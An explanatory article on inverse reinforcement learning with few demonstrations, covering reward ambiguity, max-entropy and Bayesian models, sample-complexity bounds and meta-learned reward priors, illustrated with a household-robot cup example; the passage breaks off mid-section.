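# Inverse reinforcement learning from few demonstrations, and how a learner revises its reward estimate as data arrive

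## How inverse reinforcement learning works, and why a few demonstrations leave the reward open

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what an agent is trying to achieve from examples of its behaviour. It represents the goal as a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each situation and action, and assumes that the agent is trying to make the total as large as possible. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer instead writes the reward function, and a program searches for behaviour that scores well on it.

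IRL is useful when people can do a task but cannot write down what doing it well means. Driving is the standard example. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) list some of the things a driver trades off, such as following distance, speed, lane and distance from pedestrians. They say they drive competently but could not confidently assign weights to these factors.

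A learner could also copy the expert's actions without estimating a reward, which is called behavioural cloning. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with IRL using the example of a car that must cross a city quickly. A car that has learned to turn right at a certain junction has not learned what to do at a junction the expert never visited, whereas a car that has learned to prefer fast roads with few stop signs can plan a route through streets that were not in the demonstrations. IRL is meant to generalise in this way, but that depends on the learner finding the right reward.

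### One robot, one house, one cup

Suppose a person steers a household robot once from the door of a small room to a cup. The floor is a three-by-three grid of squares. The door opens onto the bottom-left square, the cup is in the top-right square, and a carpet covers the middle square. The person takes the robot up the left wall and then along the top wall.

Each square the robot can occupy is a state, and each move it can make is an action. The dynamics are the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to the next. If the wheels slip one time in ten, the action "up" moves the robot with probability 0.9 and leaves it where it was with probability 0.1. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. States, actions, dynamics and a reward function make up a Markov decision process, the formal setting for nearly all of this work. A demonstration, or trajectory,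 is the recorded sequence of states the expert passed through and actions the expert took in one run.

To keep the arithmetic short, we assume the wheels never slip and the robot moves only up or right. It then has six routes from the door to the cup, four across the carpet and two around it.

The Q-value of an action in a state is the total future reward expected from taking that action and then acting optimally. (Most papers also discount later rewards by a factor γ slightly below 1, which this example ignores.) Suppose the reward is 10 for reaching the cup and −2 for stepping on the carpet. When the robot is one square up from the door, going up again has a Q-value of 10, and turning right onto the carpet has a Q-value of 8. A perfect expert always picks the action with the highest Q-value. The learner in IRL has the states, the actions, usually the dynamics, and some demonstrations, and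 it has to infer the rewards, which are 10 and −2 in this example.

### From Russell's question to the first methods

*Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) introduced the problem to machine learning. The learner has measurements of an agent's behaviour over time "in a variety of circumstances", measurements of what the agent senses, and a model of the environment, and must determine the reward function the agent is optimising. The variety of circumstances is an important requirement, and a single run in one room does not meet it.

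In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterised the set of all reward functions that make a given policy optimal. The set is large and always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal. To choose from this set, Ng and Russell used linear programming to efficiently find the reward under which the expert's policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This is a heuristic, as they acknowledged, because the data don't show that the expert's preferences are strong.

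Abbeel and Ng changed the goal from recovering the expert's reward to matching the expert's performance. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of each state, such as "on the carpet" or "at the cup", so that R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features and w the unknown weights. The expected total reward of a policy is then w · μ, where μ lists the policy's feature expectations, the expected discounted total of each feature. Two policies with the same μ earn the same expected total whatever w is. A learner that matches the expert's feature expectations therefore performs as well as the expert without knowing the expert's weights, and Abbeel and Ng note that their algorithm may never recover them. This avoids the ambiguity when a robot imitates the expert in the same room, but it helps less when the robot has to use the reward in another house, because the weights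 matter again there.

### Two models of an expert who makes mistakes

People wander and hesitate, and a learner that assumes a perfect expert has no good way to interpret a poor move. Most later work builds on two models that drop the assumption that the expert always takes the best action and instead assign probabilities to the expert's possible behavior.

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), model the expert one action at a time:

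P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all actions a′ available in state s. This is a Boltzmann-rational expert, who takes better actions exponentially more often. The parameter β (Ramachandran and Amir write α) sets how reliably. In the example, with Q-values of 10 and 8, β = 1 gives the expert an 88% chance of going up and avoiding the carpet, β = 0.1 gives 55%, and β = 0 gives a coin toss. Ramachandran and Amir also assume that the expert's policy does not change over time, so the probability of a whole demonstration is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

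Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model whole trajectories instead:

p(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z,

where R(τ) is the total reward along trajectory τ and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward multiplies a trajectory's probability by about 2.7. The name comes from the derivation. Many distributions over trajectories reproduce the expert's average feature counts, and this one has the highest entropy among them, meaning that it adds no preference beyond what the counts require. The formula as it stands holds for deterministic dynamics. Where chance plays a part, Ziebart and colleagues multiply by the probabilities of the transitions and accept an approximation. A later variant, maximum causal entropy IRL,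 treats chance events properly, and Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular formulation of IRL at that time.

The two models can assign different probabilities to the same demonstration. Suppose the expert cares only about reaching the cup. All six routes then earn the same reward, and the maximum-entropy model gives each a probability of 1/6, so the robot goes round the carpet with probability 1/3. In the Boltzmann model, the expert chooses each move with probability 1/2 wherever two are open. A route round the edge has two such choices before the wall forces the remaining moves, so its probability is 1/4. A route over the carpet has three choices, so its probability is 1/8. The two edge routes together have a probability of 1/2. Ziebart and colleagues object to this feature of action-by-action models, known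 as label bias, because it makes routes with few branches more likely for reasons unrelated to reward.

The maximum-entropy model did modestly better in their own test. They fitted both models to GPS records of Pittsburgh taxi drivers and predicted the routes of 7,403 trips held back from training. On average, the maximum-entropy model's predicted route overlapped the driver's actual route for 78.8% of the distance, compared with 77.3% for the action-based model and 72.4% for a rule that picks the fastest route.

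Ziebart's maximum-entropy model defines a distribution over trajectories. The method returns a single reward, with no measure of how sure the learner should be of it. Gammelli and colleagues incorrectly describe the method as finding a distribution over reward functions.

### How the fit works

Given demonstrations, maximum-entropy IRL looks for the reward that makes them most probable. For one demonstration τ_E and a reward built from features, R(τ) = w · f(τ), where f(τ) counts how often each feature occurs along the trajectory. The log-probability is

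log p(τ_E) = w · f(τ_E) − log Z.

To improve w, the learner needs the slope of this expression. The slope of the first part is f(τ_E), the expert's counts. The slope of log Z is Σ p(τ) f(τ), which is the average count over all trajectories when each has the probability that the current reward gives it. The gradient is therefore

f(τ_E) − Σ p(τ) f(τ),

the visits the expert made minus the visits the current reward predicts. The learner raises the reward of whatever the expert visited more than predicted, lowers the reward of whatever the expert visited less, and stops when the two agree. With several demonstrations, the expert's average counts take the place of f(τ_E). With a neural network in place of the weighted sum, the same difference, taken state by state, passes back through the network to its parameters.

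Listing every trajectory is infeasible in anything larger than the toy room, so Ziebart and colleagues compute the predicted visits in two sweeps. The backward sweep starts from the end of the task and adds up exponentiated reward to get the probability of each action in each state. The forward sweep starts from the initial state and follows those probabilities to compute how often the robot would visit each square. Every reward update requires both sweeps, and both require the dynamics.

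In the cup example, suppose the reward has one feature, "on the carpet", with a weight that starts at zero. All six routes are then equally likely and four cross the carpet, so the model predicts 0.67 carpet visits. The expert made none, so the gradient is −0.67 and the weight falls. The model still predicts 0.21 visits at a weight of −2, and about 0.01 at −5. Because the prediction never reaches zero, maximum likelihood keeps lowering the weight without limit. This implies that the expert would accept any detour to avoid the carpet, although the only evidence is a single run that happened to go round it.

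This does little harm when there is plenty of data, because a person who doesn't mind carpets will eventually cross one. With few demonstrations, the learner needs some way to keep the weights from growing too large. Ziebart and colleagues note that allowing for uncertainty in the measured counts amounts to penalizing large weights, with the size of the penalty depending on the uncertainty. The penalty helps, but it is based on the assumption that most weights are small, which did not come from the demonstration.

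### What one demonstration leaves open

The carpet is only one possible explanation. The person may have wanted the cup, or may have wanted the robot in that corner, perhaps to charge it, and the cup happened to be there. Or the person may have cared mainly about keeping wheels off the carpet. A flexible model adds a fourth possibility, a separate reward for each square. Each of these is a reward hypothesis, a candidate for what the expert is trying to maximise. For each hypothesis, the table gives the probability of the demonstrated route under the maximum-entropy model, and what a robot acting on that hypothesis would do after someone moves the cup to another part of the room.

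| Reward hypothesis | Probability of the demonstrated route | Behaviour once the cup has moved |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the cup | 1/6 | Goes to the cup |
| Reach that corner | 1/6 | Goes to the empty corner |
| Stay off the carpet | Up to 1/2 | Avoids the carpet and ignores the cup |
| A separate reward for each square | Up to 1 | Heads for the squares of the old route |

The figures reach 1/2 and 1 only as the rewards and penalties grow without limit. The ranking is still troubling, because the hypothesis most people would pick ties for last, and the one that fits best merely encodes the demonstrated path. The fitting procedure of the previous section easily finds that best-fitting hypothesis. The expert visits the three squares on the demonstrated route between the door and the cup more often than predicted, so the procedure raises their rewards and lowers those of the four squares off the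 route. It leaves the rewards of the door and cup squares unchanged because all six routes pass through both. A neural network that takes the robot's position or a camera image as input is flexible enough to encode the path in the same way.

More demonstrations would remove some of this ambiguity. If the expert doesn't mind the carpet, three runs round the edge have a probability of 1/27, about 4%, so a handful of such runs makes it fairly clear that the expert dislikes the carpet. Under the Boltzmann model the probability is 1/8, so the same three runs are weaker evidence. But even a thousand runs in the same room would not distinguish "reach the cup" from "reach that corner", because both goals give every route the same probability as long as the cup stays where it is. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that Russell had already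 recognised that the problem is ill-posed even with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

The early methods mostly avoided memorisation by giving the learner few weights to adjust. Ziebart and colleagues described each stretch of road by 22 hand-built features covering road type, speed, number of lanes and kinds of turn, and fitted the weights to roughly 1,850 trips. With so few weights, the learner cannot memorise a path through a network of more than 300,000 road segments. In the cup room, a designer who supplies only the features "at the cup" and "on the carpet" rules out the corner hypothesis and the square-by-square hypothesis before the robot sees any demonstrations.

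Abbeel and Ng's theory shows what the short list buys. With k features, they proved that

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

demonstrations are enough for the learner to come within ε of the expert's total reward with probability 1 − δ. For ten features, an error of a tenth of the largest possible total and 95% confidence, that is about 12,000 demonstrations; for two features it is about 1,750. These are worst-case guarantees and should overstate what an ordinary task needs, but the dependence on k is clear enough.

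The drawback is that someone has to know the right features beforehand. If the person went round the carpet because a cat was asleep on it, no weighting of "at the cup" and "on the carpet" can express that. Abbeel and Ng show that when the features capture the true reward except for some remainder, the learner's loss is at most proportional to the largest value of that remainder. This bound is reassuring if the designer missed something minor, but not if they missed something important, such as the cat. A short list of features is a strong assumption about what the expert could want, and much of the apparent success of these methods with limited data seems to come from that assumption.

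### Why demonstrations are scarce

Collecting more demonstrations is the obvious solution, but it is only sometimes easy. Ziebart and colleagues had over 3,000 hours of driving data because 25 taxi drivers were on the road anyway. A household robot has no such stream of data. Its body differs from a person's, so a recording of someone walking across the room and picking up a cup does not directly contain actions the robot can execute. Someone has to steer the robot or translate the recording into actions it can execute, and each demonstration takes that person's time.

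The number of variations is probably the harder constraint. Ten places for the cup, five cup shapes and four furniture arrangements make 200 different situations for one small errand. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of demonstrating every type of door knob. The learner needs variation to tell whether the goal is the cup or the corner, so five demonstrations from one room are less informative than five varied ones.

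The learner therefore needs something besides the demonstrations to help it choose a reward, and researchers disagree about what. Some methods use the rewards of other tasks to learn a prior, meaning the probabilities assigned to reward functions before any demonstration of the new task. Bayesian methods keep a probability distribution over rewards and narrow it as evidence comes in, while online methods keep a single estimate and correct it after each trajectory. In active learning, the robot asks for the most informative demonstration, such as one with the cup somewhere else. The newest approach uses a language model to propose reward hypotheses based on what people usually want with cups, then checks them against what the expert did. Researchers also disagree about whether inferring a reward takes fewer demonstrations than copying actions, whether a reward learned in one house works in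 another, and how much it harms the results when the learner is wrong about how the expert behaves or which rewards are possible.

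## What demonstrations can and cannot establish about a reward

A learner that watches an expert in one environment can infer the wrong reward for two reasons. First, some rewards produce exactly the same behaviour, so no number of demonstrations in that environment can distinguish them. For example, "reach the cup" and "reach that corner" produce the same behaviour as long as the cup stays in the corner. Second, a few demonstrations may not be enough to distinguish rewards that do produce different behaviour, such as one that penalises crossing the carpet and one that doesn't. More demonstrations solve only this second problem.

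### Different rewards, same behaviour

Ng and Russell's set of all rewards that make the expert's policy optimal is now called the feasible reward set. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) credits a 2021 paper with defining it explicitly. In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) favour estimating the whole set, which postpones the choice of a single reward.

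A corridor of three squares shows how different the rewards in the set can look. The robot starts at the door, and the cup is at the far end. At the door the robot can wait or advance. In the middle square it can go back or advance, and the run ends when it reaches the cup. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The table lists two rewards, the Q-values they imply, and the probability under each that a Boltzmann-rational expert with β = 1 makes each move.

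| Move | "Cup" reward | "Middle" reward | Q-value, "cup" | Q-value, "middle" | Probability under either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait at the door | 0 | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 29% |
| Door to middle | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 71% |
| Middle back to door | 0 | −10 | 8.1 | −1.9 | 13% |
| Middle to cup | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 87% |

Under both rewards, advancing is better than waiting by 0.9 and better than going back by 1.9. The expert therefore behaves identically under both, and even a million demonstrations would not show which reward is right. This is true even though the "middle" reward seems to say that the expert wants the robot in the middle of the corridor and doesn't care about the cup.

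The "middle" reward is the "cup" reward after potential shaping, which changes the reward for a move from state s to state s′ as follows:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The potential Φ can be any function of the state that is zero where a run ends. In the corridor, it is 10 in the middle and 0 elsewhere. With each move, the robot gains the discounted potential of the square it enters and loses the potential of the square it leaves. Over a whole run, these added terms cancel except for −Φ at the starting state. The total reward of every route from the same start therefore changes by the same amount, so the routes keep their ranking. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this kind of shaping never changes which policies are optimal.

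If an expert's choices follow a known model of noise, shaping also accounts for nearly all the ambiguity in the reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that, when the dynamics and noise level are known, behaviour identifies the reward only up to a potential, which is one unknown number per state. It credits this result to the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and to Cao and colleagues. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) identify one more ambiguity for rewards that depend on where an action leads, because only the average over outcomes affects behaviour. If the robot's wheels slip one time in ten, a reward of 10 for a successful move and 0 for a slip has the same effect on behaviour as a reward of 9 for either outcome.

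A perfect expert reveals less than a noisy one. Metelli and colleagues work with an explicit formula for the feasible set, which with discounting reads

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ E[V(s′)] − c(s, a).

Here V is any function of the state, E averages over the possible next states, and c is a penalty that is zero for actions the expert takes and any non-negative number for actions the expert never takes. V acts as a potential, so every feasible reward is a penalty on the actions the expert never takes, reshaped by some potential. In the corridor, both rewards give penalties of 0.9 for waiting and 1.9 for going back.

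A perfect expert never waits and never goes back, so each of these penalties could be 0, 0.9 or 900. Setting V and c to zero everywhere gives the all-zero reward that Ng and Russell described. A noisy expert makes each mistake at a rate that depends on the penalty, so a learner that knows how the mistakes arise can use them to estimate the sizes of the penalties. But doubling every reward and halving β leaves a Boltzmann-rational expert's behaviour unchanged, so a learner that does not know β cannot recover the scale of the reward.

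### Places the expert never goes

Demonstrations give no information about rewards in places that no run can reach. If the cup room has a locked cupboard, the demonstrations are consistent with any reward inside it. Skalse and colleagues prove that for a noisy expert, who eventually tries every action, this is the only ambiguity added by seeing runs instead of the policy itself.

A perfect expert may also avoid places it could have reached. Its demonstrations are consistent with a wide range of rewards there, as long as none is high enough to make a detour worthwhile. If the expert always goes around the carpet, the learner can infer that crossing it would not have been better, but not what the robot should do if someone sets it down on the carpet.

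With only a handful of demonstrations, most states are in this position, because even a noisy expert has not had time to visit them.

### Which uses the ambiguity affects

An ambiguous reward can still be useful. Skalse and colleagues propose that the ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if every reward that fits the data leads to the same answer. Planning in the same environment meets this condition. A robot that plans with the "middle" reward walks to the cup, just as it would with the "cup" reward, because going back loses 10 and waiting only delays the gain of 9.

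Comparing starting positions fails the test. Under the "cup" reward, the best achievable total is 10 from the middle and 9 from the door, while under the "middle" reward it is 0 from the middle and 9 from the door. Two rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well would therefore give opposite answers to someone deciding where to park the robot overnight. Reading the reward to find out what the expert cares about fails for the same reason, although Metelli and colleagues list interpretability among the main attractions of IRL.

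Using the reward under different dynamics raises further problems. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the ambiguity left after demonstrations in one fixed environment is specific to that environment, so demonstrations from several environments can narrow it.

All of this describes the best case, because Skalse and colleagues assume unlimited data and an expert who behaves exactly according to the learner's model. They acknowledge that human demonstrations are rarely perfectly optimal or perfectly Boltzmann-rational.

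### Picking one reward from the set

A program that needs a single reward must have a way to choose one. Ng and Russell chose by margin. More recently, *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) proposed another way. It assumes an entropy-regularised expert, who maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random, as in maximum causal entropy IRL. The weight on the bonus, α, corresponds to 1/β.

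For such an expert, every reward compatible with the policy π has the form

R(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + f(s) − γ E[f(s′)],

where f is any function of the state. The log term alone is already a compatible reward. With α = 1, an expert who advances from the door 71% of the time gets −0.34 for advancing and −1.24 for waiting, which simply restates the policy as a reward. The other two terms are shaping. Belomestny and colleagues choose the f that makes the reward as small as possible, measured by its average square over the states and actions of the expert's long-run behaviour. They prove that exactly one f does this.

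The smallest reward is a well-defined target for estimation, which the feasible set alone does not supply. There is no particular reason to think it is the expert's actual reward, and Belomestny and colleagues call it only a canonical representative. The choice is a convention, as its average shows. Adding a constant to f shifts every reward equally, so the smallest reward must average zero over the expert's behaviour, whatever average reward the expert actually received.

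The learner first fits the expert's policy by maximum likelihood, which is behavioural cloning, and then takes the logarithm and finds the best f. The estimated reward therefore contains no information beyond the cloned policy and the dynamics. When data are scarce, the expert may never wait in the demonstrations. Maximum likelihood then pushes the probability of waiting towards zero and its logarithm towards minus infinity. Belomestny and colleagues prevent this by requiring every action to have at least some minimum probability. With a minimum of 1%, the reward for waiting, before shaping, can fall to −4.6, and with a minimum of 0.01% it can fall to −9.2. In a small data set, the designer's choice of minimum would therefore determine the estimated reward.

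### How sampling error shrinks

Even if the ambiguity is harmless or a convention settles it, the learner still has to estimate the rest of the reward from a finite number of demonstrations.

Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee requires about 12,000 demonstrations in the ten-feature case. The number required grows as 1/ε², where ε is the acceptable loss, so halving the acceptable loss takes four times as many demonstrations. This is because their learner averages the expert's feature counts over the demonstrations, and the error of an average over n demonstrations shrinks as 1/√n.

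In 2007 Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, treated the problem as a game in which an opponent picks the worst possible feature weights and the learner picks a policy. They assumed that the designer knows whether each feature is good or bad, and proved that

m ≥ 2 / (ε′(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

demonstrations suffice for k features and confidence 1 − δ. The factor k in front of Abbeel and Ng's formula has gone. But ε′ is at most a third of ε, which costs a factor of nine. With ten features the new bound is about 10,800 demonstrations, hardly an improvement. With a hundred features it is about 15,000, where the old one is about 166,000. Syed and Schapire believed that the same analysis would work for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, so the saving comes from a better proof and not from a better use of the data. Their method also runs with no demonstrations at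 all, in which case it returns the policy that does best against the worst weights. That is a useful reminder of how much the features and their signs contribute before the expert has done anything.

Work on the feasible set aims at the rewards themselves. Metelli and colleagues measure error by the distance between the true set and the estimated one: the furthest that any reward in either set lies from its nearest neighbour in the other. For a task with H steps, S states and A actions, they prove that any learner needs, in the worst case, a number of samples of order

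H³SA/ε² × (log(1/δ) + S),

and that sampling every state and action equally often achieves this up to logarithmic factors. The samples are more generous than demonstrations, since the learner may ask what the expert would do, and what each action would lead to, in any state it likes. Much of the cost seems to come from learning the dynamics. The expert enters their error measure only through which actions it ever takes.

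Metelli and colleagues also found that allowing only rewards that depend on the state, a popular way to reduce the ambiguity, can make the estimate less stable. Suppose the expert's chosen action leads to the left-hand room 51% of the time and the alternative does so 50% of the time. A state-only reward must then value the left-hand room at least as highly as the right-hand one. If the learner estimates the 51% as 49%, it draws the opposite conclusion. This small error in the dynamics shifts the set of compatible state-only rewards by a large fixed amount, whereas the set without that restriction shifts only slightly.

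A learner with only recorded runs is worse off because it cannot query states that the expert did not visit. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes two targets for such a learner, a set inside the feasible set and a set that contains it, which are the tightest approximations that recorded data allow. *Offline Inverse RL* reports an upper bound of order H⁴S²C/ε² for a closely related target, so the exponent on ε is still two. The factor C is larger when the recorded data cover the relevant states less well.

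### From 1/√n to 1/n

In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) improved the exponent. Their learner looks for the reward that gives the smallest gap between the expert's total and the best achievable total, including an entropy bonus. This is maximum causal entropy IRL written as a loss to minimise. When the dynamics are deterministic, it is equivalent to maximum likelihood over the policies that the candidate rewards produce.

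They measure the result by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the expert's runs and the learner's, and by the squared error in the reward's weights. The KL divergence is the log of how much more probable a run is under the expert's policy than under the learned one, averaged over the expert's runs. The excess risk is the part of this divergence beyond what the best available reward would leave. The excess risk and the squared error both fall as 1/n in the number of demonstrations n, apart from a remainder that falls as 1/n². Earlier bounds on the excess risk fell as 1/√n.

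The improvement comes from the shape of the loss. The error in estimating the expert's average feature counts still shrinks only as 1/√n, and it shifts the estimated weights by a proportional amount. But the loss is roughly quadratic near its minimum, so a small shift in the weights raises it in proportion to the square of the shift, which shrinks as 1/n.

Suppose 200 demonstrations give a certain excess risk. Reducing that risk tenfold takes about 20,000 demonstrations at the old rate and about 2,000 at the new one. The error in the weights, however, still falls as 1/√n, because their squared error falls as 1/n. Making the weights ten times more accurate therefore takes 100 times as many demonstrations.

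The number of demonstrations limits how accurately any method can estimate the reward weights. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove this for deterministic dynamics and an expert who fits the model. For any estimator, there is some possible expert for which the squared error is at least of order d/n with probability at least one half, where d is the number of weights and n is the number of demonstrations. This holds for large enough n, even if the learner already knows roughly where the true weights are. When actions have random outcomes, that randomness adds to the variation between runs, and the upper and lower bounds on the error may not match. Whether a computationally practical algorithm can close that gap is an open question.

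The theorem assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features supplied in advance. It also assumes that the policies the learner fits are entropy-regularised, which makes the policy for each reward unique and the loss smooth. The learner needs access to the environment, because evaluating a candidate reward requires working out how an agent would behave under it. The expert need not fit the model, but if it doesn't, the learner converges on the best reward in its class, which may still be poor.

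The list of known features matters most. Belomestny and colleagues do without one and assume only that the expert's Q-values vary smoothly with the state. The squared error of their canonical reward then falls, up to logarithmic factors, as N raised to the power −2s/(v + 2s), where N is the number of recorded steps, v the number of variables that describe the state and s the degree of smoothness. With s = 2, reducing the squared error tenfold takes about a hundred times as much data when there are four variables and about ten thousand times as much when there are twelve. They also prove a lower bound with the same exponent, so no other estimator can improve the exponent under the same assumptions.

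### Why the learner pins down some weights sooner than others

In directions where the bowl is steep, a small change in a weight raises the loss noticeably, so the data determine that weight well. In flat directions, quite different weights fit the data almost equally well. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour derive a formula for the bowl's curvature. With deterministic dynamics and a single feature, it reduces to the variance of the feature's total across the runs that the reward predicts, divided by α.

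In the cup room, all six routes end at the cup, so the feature "at the cup" has the same total in every run. Its variance and curvature are zero, so the formula correctly gives the extreme case of slow learning, in which no number of demonstrations will reveal the feature's weight. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove in general that the directions of zero curvature are exactly the changes to the weights that leave the distribution over runs unchanged, such as changes that amount to potential shaping.

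The feature "on the carpet" varies between runs, and how much it varies depends on the expert. The table uses the maximum-entropy model with α = 1.

| True carpet weight | Share of runs that cross the carpet | Curvature | Typical error in the weight after 1,000 runs | Chance that five runs all avoid the carpet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.4% |
| −2 | 21% | 0.17 | 0.08 | 30% |
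| −5 | 1.3% | 0.013 | 0.28 | 94% |

An expert who strongly dislikes the carpet almost never crosses it, so the learner gets little evidence of how strong the dislike is. This hardly matters for a robot that will work in the same room, since carpet weights of −5 and −7 lead to nearly the same behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's measure of weight error therefore counts errors in flat directions less. This makes their guarantee weaker for anyone who wants to know the weights themselves. Converting it into a guarantee on the carpet weight requires dividing by the curvature, 0.013, which makes the bound on the squared error about 76 times larger.

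### One to five demonstrations

The theorem establishes the 1/n rate for the error only when n is large enough. For the cup room, at 95% confidence, the version of this condition in the proof requires about 330 demonstrations if the expert is indifferent to the carpet and about 5,600 if the true weight is −5. These figures are for one weight in a room with nine squares. Such conditions are usually pessimistic, and the rate may well hold for smaller n, but for it to hold at five demonstrations, the condition would have to overstate the number needed by a factor of about 66 in the first case and more than 1,100 in the second.

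Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove a version that holds for any n, with larger constants. For five demonstrations, an indifferent expert and weights that the designer has limited to between −5 and 5, the theorem bounds the excess risk at about 800. In this room, the excess risk could not exceed 2.2 even if the learner chose the worst weight available. Nearly all of the 800 comes from the remainder term, which is about 27 times the main term after five demonstrations and becomes negligible after thousands.

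The last column of the table shows that five runs that all avoid the carpet are quite likely if the weight is −2 and almost certain if it is −5. When no run crosses the carpet, a lower weight always makes the data more likely, so the maximum likelihood estimate is whatever lower limit the designer has set, whether that is −5 or −50.

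## Learning a prior over rewards from other tasks

When every run in the cup room avoids the carpet, maximum likelihood pushes the carpet weight down to whatever limit the designer has set. Experience with other tasks can provide a less arbitrary limit. Suppose the robot has worked in other houses, and the carpet weights fitted to their owners had a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner can use a Gaussian with this mean and standard deviation as its prior for the new owner, then choose the most probable weight given the prior and the demonstrations, known as the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. The estimate is −2.2 after one run that avoids the carpet and −2.6 after five.

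Xu and colleagues argue for this approach on the grounds that related tasks share structure even though their rewards differ. A robot moving through a home should avoid obstacles and keep a reasonable distance from people, whatever its errand. The rewards relevant to household errands are a small part of all those one could define on camera images, so demonstrations of old errands can narrow the search for a new errand's reward. Xu and colleagues think people can likewise infer a stranger's goal from one or two examples because they have spent years watching others do similar things. Training on many tasks so that a new task from the same family needs little data is called meta-learning.

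### Fitting the prior and the rewards together

The learner in the example already knew the other owners' weights, but usually a learner has to infer those from demonstrations too. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, do this with a hierarchical model in which each task's reward comes from a prior that all the tasks share. That prior is unknown, so they put a probability distribution, called a hyperprior, over possible priors. Demonstrations of any one task then shift the estimate of the shared prior, which shifts the reward estimates for all the other tasks.

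They tested the model on small random environments with a single 50-step demonstration per task. Its advantage grew as they added tasks, while a model that assumed one common reward for all the demonstrations slowly got worse because that assumption became less accurate with each new task. However, Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the inference computationally intractable even for finite environments of moderate size.

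A single shared prior can also be a poor summary. If half of all owners hate having wheels on the carpet and half don't care, a prior centred on the average suits neither group. Choi and Kim's 2012 paper, *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, groups rewards into clusters without fixing the number of clusters in advance. After M trajectories, a new trajectory has prior probability n/(M + α) of sharing the reward of a cluster with n members, and α/(M + α) of having a new reward. With 12 earlier trajectories and α = 1, the probability of a new reward is 1/13, or about 8%. The learner then weights each option by how well it explains the new trajectory.

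In a simulated highway task, Choi and Kim measured suboptimality, the true reward lost by acting on the inferred reward instead of the true one. For a new trajectory, it was 0.30 to 0.32 when the learner used the clusters and 0.41 when it used that trajectory alone. In a gridworld with few trajectories per reward, however, the learner could not identify which trajectories shared a reward, and clustering did no better than treating each one separately.

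Gleave and Habryka found a much cheaper way to share information. They fit a separate set of reward weights θᵢ to each task and subtract a penalty from the log-likelihood,

(λ/2) ‖θᵢ − θ̄‖²,

where θ̄ is the average of the current weights over all tasks. Each update is then the usual difference between the expert's visits and the predicted ones, minus λ(θᵢ − θ̄), which pulls the task back towards the average. This is equivalent to a Gaussian prior with variance 1/λ whose centre the learner keeps re-estimating as it goes.

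The test environment was a nine-by-nine grid of dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver. One expert liked silver, another liked gold, and a third liked both. The learner received 1,000 demonstrations from two experts and between 1 and 100 from the remaining one. It did not know which squares held what, so it had to learn a separate reward for every square. With λ = 0.1, it reached a near-optimal policy after two demonstrations in all five runs, and after one in the best run. Ordinary single-task IRL needed at least 50 demonstrations in its best run, and several of its runs still earned a negative total reward after 100.

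For the experts who liked only one metal, the method failed when it had no demonstrations of the target task. Pooling all the demonstrations also failed. The other tasks therefore weren't enough to identify the reward, but they narrowed the possibilities enough that one or two trajectories from the target task could identify it. The strength of the prior also mattered, with both λ = 0.01 and λ = 1 giving erratic results when there were very few demonstrations. Gleave and Habryka suspect that the stronger penalty made the estimate depend too much on which trajectories the other experts happened to produce. By 20 demonstrations, all the settings did well.

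This is an easy case because all three experts used the same map. The learner could carry over which squares are bad, but that would be useless on a map with the lava somewhere else. A neural network that computes rewards from an image could learn that lava is bad wherever it lies. Gleave and Habryka point out that their penalty doesn't extend naturally to such a network, because some parameters affect the rewards much more than others.

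### Learning where a neural network should start

MandRIL, a method by Xu and colleagues, learns initial parameters θ for a reward network so that a few gradient steps on a new task's demonstrations lead to a good reward function. It adapts model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), a general technique that Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in 2017.

For each training task, the learner splits the demonstrations into two groups. It uses the first group for an ordinary maximum-entropy update, called the inner step:

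φ = θ − α ∇L_train(θ).

Here L_train is the negative log-probability of the first group of demonstrations, α is the step size, and φ is the network adapted to this task. The learner then computes L_test(φ), the same loss for the second group, and changes θ so as to reduce the sum of these outer losses over tasks:

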